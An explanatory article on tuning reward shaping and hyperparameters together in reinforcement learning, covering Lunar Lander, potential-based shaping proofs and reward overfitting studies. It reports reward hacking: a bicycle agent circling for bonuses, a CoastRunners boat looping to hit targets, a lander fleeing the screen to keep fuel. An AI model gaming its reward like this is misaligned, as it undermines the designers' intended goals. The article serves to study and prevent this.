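# Tuning reward shaping and hyperparameters together in reinforcement learning: when it helps and when it misleads

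## How an agent is trained: rewards, shaping terms and hyperparameters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. Researchers have used the method to train game players, walking robots and language models. Before training starts, someone has to write the reward formula, which usually contains extra terms to guide learning, and choose the hyperparameters, the settings of the learning algorithm that the agent doesn't learn.

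Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* that hyperparameters and rewards are each hard to tune without a good choice of the other. Earlier work supplies one or the other for familiar benchmarks. For new tasks, which have neither, designers increasingly use an automated search that tries many combinations and keeps the best. Whether this produces the behaviour they wanted depends a good deal on the measure used to pick the best.

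### The lander and its return

In Lunar Lander, a small test problem in the Gymnasium software library, a simulated craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and should land on a pad. Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the problem's documentation, defines the *state* at each moment as eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the angle, the angular velocity, and one for each of the two legs that shows whether it is touching the ground. The agent has four *actions*: do nothing, fire the main engine, fire the left engine, or fire the right engine. (Another version has continuous throttles.) A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. One attempt at landing is an *episode*. It ends when the body of the craft hits the ground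 or the craft leaves the screen or comes to rest, and a time limit cuts it off after 1,000 steps.

The agent's aim in training is to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A small change in γ can greatly change how much a late reward counts. A reward of 100 at step 300 adds 4.9 to the return counted from the first step if γ = 0.99, and 74 if γ = 0.999. Dierkes and colleagues used both values as baselines for this problem, 0.999 for one learning algorithm and 0.99 for another. Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.99 makes a landing at step 300 count about a fifteenth as much relative to a point earned at the start, even though the reward formula stays the same.

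Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) note in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* that researchers often treat γ as a hyperparameter that makes training tractable, and then usually evaluate the trained agent with no discounting. This differs from the natural view of γ as part of the task, expressing how much the designer cares about the future.

### Shaping terms and reward weights

The most direct reward for the lander would be 100 points for coming to rest on the pad and nothing otherwise. This reward is close to useless at the start of training, because an untrained policy fires the engines more or less at random and almost every episode ends in a crash that scores zero. The algorithm learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, which it can't do when every attempt has the same score. If random firing produced a safe landing once in ten thousand episodes, the agent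 would need about that many episodes to get its first useful signal.

*Reward shaping* adds extra rewards along the way. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to animal training. The lander's standard reward contains several shaping terms. The agent gains points for getting closer to the pad and for slowing down, and loses points for the reverse and for tilting. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of firing a side engine subtracts 0.03. On the last step, crashing or leaving the screen brings −100 points, and coming to rest brings +100. According to a comment in the lander's source code, also included in the software package plangym, moving from the top of the screen to a standstill on the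 pad earns about 100 to 140 points, and a craft that drifts away again loses them. Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, uses the same idea of taking back points when progress is reversed. The documentation counts an episode of 200 points or more as a solution.

Dierkes and colleagues write the whole thing as a weighted sum:

$$\tilde r = \alpha\,( w_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + w_{\text{contact}}\, r_{\text{contact}} - w_{\text{vel}}\, r_{\text{vel}} - w_{\text{tilt}}\, r_{\text{tilt}} - r_{\text{fuel}} + r_{\text{terminal}} )$$

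Each $w$ is a *reward weight*, which sets how much one term counts. The defaults are 100 for distance, velocity and tilt and 10 for leg contact. The factor α is the *reward scale*, which multiplies every term. Fuel and the final ±100 have no adjustable weight because Dierkes and colleagues treated fuel use as a fixed physical property of the craft and the final reward as the goal that shaping is meant to help the agent reach. The result, $\tilde r$, is the *training reward*, which is the number the agent actually receives.

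A designer can't work out good weights for the reward terms from the task alone. A heavy tilt penalty might keep the craft upright or might discourage it from leaning over to steer, depending partly on the learning algorithm.

### Two algorithms and their settings

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of two algorithms that recur throughout the research on tuning. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It clips the ratio of new to old probability to a narrow range around 1, so moving the policy beyond that range in one update does not further improve the training objective.

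Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), from *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), maximises the reward plus a bonus for the policy's randomness (entropy). A coefficient called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. SAC is off-policy, meaning it can keep learning from experience that earlier versions of the policy collected, whereas PPO needs fresh experience from the current version.

Both are still relevant. For example, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents PPO's clipped objective as the background to its own method.

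Searches most often adjust the hyperparameters below. For the lander, Dierkes and colleagues started from the baseline values shown.

| Hyperparameter | What it sets | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each correction to the network's weights | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Discount factor γ | How much later rewards count | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Batch size | Number of recorded steps behind each correction | 64 | 256 |
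| Clipping range | How far an update can profitably shift an action's probability; at 0.2, from 0.50 up to 0.60 or down to 0.40 | 0.2 | – |
| Entropy coefficient | Size of PPO's own, optional bonus for random behaviour | 0.01 | – |
| Advantage estimation λ | How far the judgement of an action rests on rewards observed later, as against predicted ones | 0.98 | – |
| Target update rate τ | How quickly a slow-moving copy of the value estimates follows the current ones | – | 0.01 |

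The learning rate is a well-known source of trouble. If it is too small, the agent barely improves in the time available, and if it is too large, one bad batch can ruin a policy that had been working. OpenAI, which developed PPO, said good results with this family of methods are hard to get partly because the methods are sensitive to step size. It offered PPO as easier to tune, though the PPO column still has six settings.

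### Two nested loops

A *configuration* is one complete choice of reward weights, reward scale and hyperparameters. The search for a good one uses two nested loops. In the outer loop, a search procedure proposes a configuration. In the inner loop, the learning algorithm trains an agent from scratch with those hyperparameters on that reward. For the lander, this takes a million steps under the PPO baseline. The outer loop then measures how well the trained agent does the task, records the score, and uses it to choose the next configuration. Because chance affects every training run, a careful search trains several agents per configuration, each from a different random *seed*, and averages their scores.

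In symbols, Dierkes and colleagues look for

$$(\theta^*, w^*, \alpha^*) \in \arg\max_{\theta,\, w,\, \alpha}\; \mathcal{O}_{\text{goal}}\big(A_\theta(\mathcal{M}_{\alpha,w})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{\alpha,w}$ is the environment with its reward weighted and scaled, $A_\theta$ is the learning algorithm with hyperparameters θ, and $\mathcal{O}_{\text{goal}}$ is the *task metric*, the score by which the outer loop judges a finished agent. For the lander they used the time it takes to land, and less is better. The agent never sees this number during training. That is convenient, because the metric can then be as sparse as the designer likes: one figure for a whole episode is no good for teaching the lander to steer, but it is perfectly good for comparing two landers that have already learned.

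The second measure is needed because the search can change the scale of each agent's own return. Suppose one configuration uses the default reward and another doubles every coefficient in it, including the implicit 1 in front of the fuel and landing terms. For any policy, the second return is twice the first, so the same policy is best under both. If both runs end with that policy, the two landers fly identically, but one scores 220 and the other 440. A search that ranked them by return would select the second and then try doubling the coefficients again.

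Rescaling the reward is the crudest way to raise the score without improving the flying, but changing a single weight can also do it. Raising the leg-contact weight from 10 to 100 adds 180 points to every two-legged landing, even if the landing is no better. The discount factor γ can have the same effect. In the earlier figures, a landing bonus worth 4.9 under one value of γ is worth 74 under another. A search over γ and the weights together can therefore find many ways to raise the score without changing how the agent flies. Configurations can be compared only on a measure whose definition doesn't depend on their settings.

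Rescaling the reward can still change the behaviour, however. Doubling the reward does not change how policies rank by return alone, but SAC adds an entropy bonus to the return, and the bonus does not double. Dividing the whole objective by two gives the original reward with half the temperature, so the agent has less incentive to act randomly. *Soft Actor-Critic* uses this equivalence to drop the temperature from its formulas and fold it into the reward scale. The reward scale is therefore worth tuning for SAC, and the task metric can distinguish a useful change of scale from an inflated score.

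### The reward design problem

Why have two measures at all? If the designer can score a landing, the obvious training reward is that score. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the general argument against this. They separated the reward that drives an agent's learning from a *fitness function*, the designer's own measure of how well the agent has done, and asked which reward produces the agent with the highest fitness. This is the reward design problem. They called its solution the optimal reward function; Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, supplied a name for the problem itself. The formula comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*:

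$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle}\, \{ F(h) \}$$

Here $F(h)$ is the fitness of a history $h$, which is everything that happens as agent $A$ learns from reward $r$ in environment $E$. The formula averages fitness over the chance events in a lifetime and over the environments the agent might meet, then selects the reward with the highest average from $\mathcal{R}_A$, the set available to that agent. Fitness here covers the whole lifetime, including the agent's poor early attempts, whereas Dierkes and colleagues score only the finished policy.

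The set of candidates includes a reward that copies the fitness function, so the optimal reward can never have lower expected fitness than the copy. This guarantee covers only the exact optimum. A real search estimates fitness from a limited number of runs, so it can choose a worse reward because of a lucky run. Another reward can do strictly better than the copy because real agents explore haphazardly, learn slowly and run out of time, and a different reward can compensate for these limits. An agent that could work out the best policy for any reward would gain nothing from a substitute.

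One of their experiments shows the effect. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with a box in each of two corners. A closed box can contain food, which the agent gets only by opening the box and eating on the very next step. Fitness is the amount of food eaten. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent can't raise its fitness during that time. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, which made opening boxes worthwhile even while they were empty. When food arrived, the agent already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. Under the best reward that depended only on eating, the agent still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. Some rewards encouraged opening too much, and their agents kept the boxes open even more often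 but spent too little time eating.

The optimal reward has the subscript $A$ because it is optimal for one particular agent, with its own algorithm and hyperparameters. The researchers scored each candidate reward at the best of several settings of learning rate and exploration rate, so they were already tuning the reward and hyperparameters together, though only on a coarse grid. If they had used a single setting, they might have chosen a reward that worked well there but poorly at other settings, a problem now known as reward overfitting. They also treated the discount factor γ as part of the agent and kept it out of the fitness function, which measured the total food eaten without discounting.

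### Goal, metric and reward

The *intended goal* is what the designers want, whether or not anything measures it. For the lander, this might be a gentle, upright touchdown on the pad without wasting fuel. The *task metric* is the score people use in place of this goal to compare trained agents. The *training reward* is the number the agent learns from.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the intended goal. The lander's training reward is a proxy because it includes a final 100 points for coming to rest, whether on or off the pad. A craft that settles nearby loses some of the approach points but keeps this bonus. Landing time is also a proxy, since it doesn't measure fuel use or distance from the pad.

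*Reward hacking* means scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse on the intended goal. The documentation of rlai, a personal software project for reinforcement learning, gives an example. Its designer wanted the lander to save fuel and considered rewarding it for the fuel left at the end. If the agent receives that reward unconditionally, it can learn to veer off the screen immediately, which ends the episode with a nearly full tank and no landing. A lander that crashes because its learning rate was too high is not reward hacking, since it does badly on both the proxy and the goal.

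An outer search with a sensible task metric would discard that lander because it never lands. This is the main protection the two-loop arrangement offers, but it covers only the inner loop. If the metric itself leaves something out, the search will favour configurations that exploit the omission, and the more configurations it tries, the more likely it is to find one. A search that scores only landing time would not reject a lander that comes down fast, far from the pad and with its engines at full burn, so someone has to watch the lander fly to catch such problems.

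## The bicycle that rode in circles: when a shaping bonus changes the best policy

The lander gains points for approaching the pad and loses them if it drifts away. A well-known experiment with a simulated bicycle shows why the penalty for drifting away matters.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. As with the lander, a beginner would have learned very little from a reward for arrival alone, so the researchers added a bonus for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

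The learning algorithm worked correctly, since circling earned reward on every lap, so the fault was in the bonus. About twenty years later, other researchers used newer algorithms and no shaping to train a single agent that both balanced a bicycle model and steered it to the target.

A second example comes from the video game CoastRunners, in which players race boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that was trained on this score and found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The agent caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy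 from finishing the race to going in circles.

An outer search that judged policies by whether the bicycle reached the goal would reject the one that rode in circles. OpenAI had put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score reflected finishing the race, but a search that used that score as its task metric would have ranked the boat in the lagoon above one that finished.

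### When the loop is worth more than the goal

A much smaller problem is enough to calculate when circling pays. An agent stands one step from a goal worth 10, and reaching the goal ends the episode. Every step towards the goal pays a bonus $b$, and every step away pays nothing. The agent can finish now, or it can step back and forth for ever:

$$V_{\text{finish}} = b + 10, \qquad V_{\text{loop}} = 0 + \gamma b + 0 + \gamma^3 b + \dots = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma^2}$$

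The loop starts with a step away, so its first bonus arrives one step late, and after that a bonus arrives on every second step. Setting the two values equal gives the largest bonus that doesn't make the loop better than finishing:

$$b^* = \frac{10}{\gamma/(1-\gamma^2) - 1}$$

| Discount factor γ | Finishing, b = 1 | Looping for ever, b = 1 | Break-even bonus b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 4.74 | 2.68 |
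| 0.99 | 11 | 49.75 | 0.205 |
| 0.999 | 11 | 499.75 | 0.020 |

A bonus of 1 is safe at γ = 0.9 but misleads the agent once γ rises above about 0.956. A designer who tuned the bonus at γ = 0.9 could settle on 1 or even 2 and see every agent go straight to the goal. If a colleague then raised γ to 0.99 to make the agent more far-sighted, the same bonus would make it circle. A time limit of 1,000 steps wouldn't help much, because at γ = 0.99 the rewards after that point make up less than 0.01% of the loop's value. Changing the reward scale wouldn't help either.

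In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox uses nearly the same reward as a teaching example, with 1 for a step towards the goal on a grid and 0 for any other step. His version has no discounting, so an agent that loops forever can collect unlimited reward, which makes looping better than reaching the goal however small the bonus is.

### Shaping that cancels out

A year after the bicycle, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward leave the best policy alone. They modelled the task as a Markov decision process, in which the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and the action. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless, as utility theory had long established. They proved that a designer can also add, for any move from state $s$ to state $s'$, a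 shaping term of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here Φ, the *potential*, can be any function that gives each state a number. The shaping bonus adds reward when the agent moves to a state with higher potential and subtracts reward when it moves to one with lower potential, with a correction for the discount factor.

The proof that this form is sufficient takes one line of algebra. Take any path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and add up the discounted shaping along it:

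$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

For each state $s_t$ between the two ends of the path, the agent gains $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ on arriving and loses the same amount on leaving, so the sum telescopes and only the terms for the two ends remain. If the path goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term for the far end shrinks to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy and the ranking of all the others stay the same.

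The small example shows the cancellation in numbers. Let Φ be −b times the distance to the goal, so that Φ is −b where the agent stands, −2b one step further back, and 0 at the goal. Finishing now pays $0 - (-b) = b$ in shaping. A step away pays $b - 2\gamma b$, and the step back pays $2b - \gamma b$. With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, these come to −0.98 and 1.01. One full lap is worth

$$(b - 2\gamma b) + \gamma(2b - \gamma b) = b(1-\gamma^2)$$

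and an endless series of laps is worth $b(1-\gamma^2)/(1-\gamma^2) = b$. Both routes collect exactly b from shaping, whatever the values of b and γ. Finishing also brings the 10, so it always wins.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the task. Any other added reward can make a bad policy look best in some task, though not necessarily in every task. The plain bonus of 1 is not potential-based, yet it is harmless at γ = 0.9 with a goal reward of 10. If the goal reward were only 3, the same bonus would mislead, because finishing would bring 4 and the loop would still bring 4.74. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, describe potential shaping as preserving the set of optimal policies under arbitrary transition dynamics, which are the rules by which actions lead to new states. A designer who knows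 these rules has more freedom in choosing a bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

The shaping formula must use the agent's own γ, so a search that changes γ must recompute the shaping term each time. Suppose the search lowers the agent's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99 while the environment's code still uses 0.999 for shaping. Each step's bonus is then the correct shaping term plus a remainder of 0.009Φ(s′). An agent that stays in a state with a potential of 100 collects an extra 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 90 if it stays forever. A designer who uses the simple difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus makes a similar mistake, with a remainder of (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

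### Episodes that end

The argument so far assumed an endless path, but training usually proceeds in episodes. The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ then remains, and the agent's actions affect its size because they help decide where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example in which this changes the best policy. From one state the agent can step to either of two end states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With a potential of 0 at the start, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The first end state therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it is in practically all applications.

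Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends in. The last step then subtracts the potential the agent has built up, so both endings are again worth what the original reward assigned them. An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials.

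The rule also covers episodes that a time limit cuts off. In the distance example, the goal already has a potential of zero, but an agent that runs out of time five steps away ends in a state with a potential of −5b. The code has to use zero for that state when the episode ends there, but can use its usual potential when the agent only passes through.

### What a finite training run finds

An unchanged best policy helps only if training finds it. How potential-based shaping affects the search for it became clearer when Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared shaping with a much simpler change to the learner. His proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of *Q-values*. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the future discounted reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm corrects the entry it has just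 used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate. Take one learner that receives the shaping term, and another that receives none but whose table starts out higher by Φ(s) in every row. Suppose both have the same experience. The first learner's correction contains $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ because the shaping supplies it. The second learner's correction contains the same two terms, since its estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(s′) and its estimate for the current state is higher by Φ(s). Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at Φ(s) for the whole of training.

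This gap is the same for every action in a given state, so the two learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all such learners do. In the small example, shaping with Φ = −b × distance is the same as lowering each square's starting values by b for every step between it and the goal. Wiewiora concluded that in a problem with a table of states, a designer might as well set the starting values and skip the shaping. A neural network has no such table, so the shaping term can still be useful there.

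The equivalence also shows how a potential can slow learning. Researchers already knew that starting values have a large effect on how long an agent takes to find a goal. If the values start too low, the time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start high enough and the environment is deterministic, it grows only polynomially, because every untried action looks promising. A badly chosen potential can therefore leave the best policy unchanged but make it take too long to learn in any practical training run.

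Some kinds of shaping, however, preserve or improve guarantees about learning time. Grześ reports a condition from earlier work on R-max, an algorithm that treats everything it hasn't tried often enough as if it led to the best possible outcome. Shaping preserves this optimism, and with it the algorithm's guarantees, if the potential of each state is at least as high as the state's true value under the best policy. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) added shaped rewards to exploration methods that favour unfamiliar states. They proved that particular choices of shaping reduce the number of steps an agent needs without lowering its eventual performance, and their experiments supported this. The guarantee depends on the choice of shaping and on the exploration scheme, so it doesn't cover every bonus a designer might add to PPO.

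*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows most clearly how much the starting Q-values matter. Müller and Kudenko began with what should be the ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the best action in any state earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and every worse action earns less, so the agent only has to learn which actions earn zero. On a 25-by-25 grid, an agent whose Q-values all started at 0 learned quickly, though its performance took a while to settle. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 failed to find a good route within 100,000 steps.

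This happens because of the first correction to each entry. When all entries still have the same starting value $Q_0$, the correction is positive only if the reward for the step, including shaping, exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_0$. If $Q_0$ is 1, even the best action earns less than this threshold, so the agent switches to the others. If $Q_0$ is −1, some bad actions earn more than the threshold, so the agent repeats them.

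Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential. Lowering Φ by $c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state except those that end an episode adds $c$ to the reward for each ordinary step. Choosing $c = (1-\gamma)Q_0 - r$, where $Q_0$ is the starting value and $r$ is the usual reward per step, makes the first correction positive exactly when the unshifted shaping is positive. They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95, using starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, only agents whose shift matched their starting value learned the best route within 250,000 steps.

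When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift was again the only one that worked, but unreliably. Some runs learned very fast and others never did. For a starting value of 0, the formula gives c = 1, which lowers the potential of every ordinary square by 20. The potential of end states has to stay at zero, so ending an episode anywhere adds 20 to the reward, even when the agent has run out of time. Some agents kept going back to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. In principle, unlimited training would correct this, because the best policy is still to go to the goal.

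They also tried the shift with a neural network on two standard test problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of −1. The potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of c = 0 and c = 1, and it did best with c = 1, which cancels the penalty per step. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, any shift of zero or below sped up learning, and any shift above zero ruined it. These are small problems, and on the grid the potential was a perfect guide to the goal, but the experiments show that potentials with the same best policy can lead to either quick success or complete failure. The shift is one more setting to tune, and its best value depends on γ, the reward per step and the learner's starting values.

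Changing the size of the potential can't have the same effect. Müller and Kudenko found that, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the potentials can span a range of at most 1 before the first visit to an end state starts to give the wrong signal.

Discounting can also make a sensible potential reward steps away from the goal. With Φ = −distance and γ = 0.99, an agent 200 steps from the goal earns 200 − 0.99 × 199 = 2.99 for a step towards it and 200 − 0.99 × 201 = 1.01 for a step away. Because both are positive, an agent that tries the wrong direction first may repeat it. Steps away earn a positive bonus at any distance beyond 99 steps. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential has some errors of this kind for small enough changes, and they used potentials that grow exponentially to reduce these errors.

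### Why most practical shaping is not potential-based

The theorem is more than 25 years old, but designers often don't use it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning and judged that 13 clearly used shaping. They examined eight of those closely, partly by writing to the researchers. Only two of the eight acknowledged using shaping, none separated it from the reward it was meant to assist, and none discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged.

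Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of some original reward, so it doesn't help a designer who never wrote that reward down separately. Such a reward is hard to write for driving, because a good drive involves progress, safety, comfort, legality and fuel use, and the people affected disagree about how much each should count. Designers tend to put everything they can think of into one formula and adjust the weights until the car drives acceptably. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way.

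Many of the terms also describe how the car drives. Knox and colleagues list rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. Suppose a designer turned the first of these into a potential Φ that falls as the car moves away from the centre. A car that weaved out and back would lose points on the way out and recover them on the way back, apart from discounting. The term wouldn't discourage weaving over the whole drive, because a potential can't change which drive is best. A designer who thinks weaving is bad in itself wants the best policy to change, so the penalty belongs in the original reward. If staying central is only a hint to help an agent early in training, the designer should want the cancellation. Most of the published formulas leave it unclear which purpose was intended.

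One of the shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely had been used to train cars in a racing game. The researchers who trained the cars reported that they didn't take the best line, partly because the reward always drew them to the centre of the track. Knox and colleagues found nothing as drastic as the circling bicycle in the driving research. They suggest that trial and error removes such loops, since a designer who sees a car going in circles will change the reward. A designer is much more likely to miss a car that keeps too close to the centre.

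A designer can limit the risk without a potential function by reducing the shaping to zero during training, so that the agent finishes on the original reward alone. Knox recommends writing the original reward first, adding any shaping as a separate function, and plotting both returns as training proceeds. If a bicycle had learned to circle, the plot would show the return with shaping still climbing while the return without it stayed flat.

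## The Hungry Thirsty gridworld: rewards that work only with the settings they were tuned on

A shaping bonus of 1 can send an agent straight to its goal when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and trap it in a loop when γ is 0.99. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how common such reversals are. The researchers trained agents on thousands of rewards for one small task, then changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, and found that the same rewards usually stopped doing well.

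### The grid and its four-number rewards

Hungry Thirsty comes from the same 2009 work by Singh, Lewis and Barto as the grid with two boxes. An agent spends 200 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one random corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. It can move in four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent isn't thirsty. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back to the water.

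The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers [a, b, c, d] define it. The agent receives a when it is hungry and thirsty, b when it is only hungry, c when it is only thirsty, and d when it is neither. The task metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. Agents can learn from that reward, but many learn faster from one that gives extra guidance. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found, in a version of the task that never ends, was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which penalizes hunger slightly less when the agent is not thirsty.

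Booth and colleagues chose each number in the reward from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped rewards that obviously made endless drinking the best policy, which left 5,196. For each combination of reward and setting, they trained ten tabular Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes. They scored agents by total steps without hunger over all of training, so a slow learner scored lower even if it ended up with a good policy. The scores below are those totals divided by the number of episodes, or the average steps without hunger per episode, out of 200.

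### What counts as overfitting

In supervised learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Booth and colleagues carried the idea over to rewards. The reward takes the place of the model, and the *learning contexts* take the place of the data. A learning context is one choice of algorithm, hyperparameters and task, everything needed for training except the reward. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to a context or group of contexts $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ does worse there but better over the wider range of contexts $D$:

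$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D_1}}[M(\tau)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D}}[M(\tau)]$$

Here $M(\tau)$ is the task metric for a trajectory τ, the record of one episode, and $\pi_{r,D}$ is the policy that training produces from reward $r$ in context $D$. Two of the rewards fit the definition if $D$ gives equal weight to two discount factors:

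| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] | 49.6 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| [−1.0, −1.0, 0.0, 1.0] | 30.0 | 49.4 | 39.7 |

The first reward does better at γ = 0.99 but worse on average, so it is overfit to γ = 0.99. A designer who will only use γ = 0.99 should still choose it. Overfitting matters when someone later changes the settings or uses the same reward to compare algorithms.

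### How far the rankings changed

Booth and colleagues tested three hypotheses, each stronger than the one before. The weakest was that some rewards work in one context and fail in another. They picked the rewards whose scores had changed most and trained new agents on them, 1,000 for each Q-learning setting and 30 for each algorithm with a neural network. The differences held up:

| Reward | Better setting | Score | Worse setting | Score |
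|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1.0, −1.0, −1.0, 0.1] | γ = 0.8 | 47.1 | γ = 0.99 | 6.3 |
| [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | learning rate 0.05 | 38.9 | learning rate 0.25 | 13.8 |
| [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] | DDQN | 27.8 | A2C | 3.0 |

DDQN is a form of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. A2C is an older relative of PPO without the clipping. Training one of these agents took 3 to 11 minutes, so the researchers compared algorithms using only 107 rewards, all written by people in their study of experts.

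The second hypothesis was that the best reward in one context isn't the best in another. In the first round, the best reward changed with every change of discount factor or learning rate, and with five of the six changes of algorithm. The exception was the change between PPO and A2C, since the plain task metric [0, 0, 1, 1] was best under both. For the Q-learning settings, the researchers then used 1,000 new runs to compare each setting's best reward with the top three from another setting. The setting's own best reward did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

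The other two comparisons weaken this result. At γ = 0.8, the reward that had won at γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], scored 53.6 and the original winner scored 43.8. At γ = 0.5, the corresponding scores were 50.3 and 49.4. Ten runs had been too few to find the best reward, and this one did well at all three discount factors. It was less robust to the learning rate, scoring 26.9 at a rate of 0.25, while [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05] scored 38.3.

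The strongest hypothesis was that a designer can infer almost nothing about how all the rewards rank in one context from their ranking in another. Booth and colleagues tested this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Tau is 1 if every pair of rewards has the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair has the opposite order, and 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree. The last column shows tau converted to the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

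| Contexts compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
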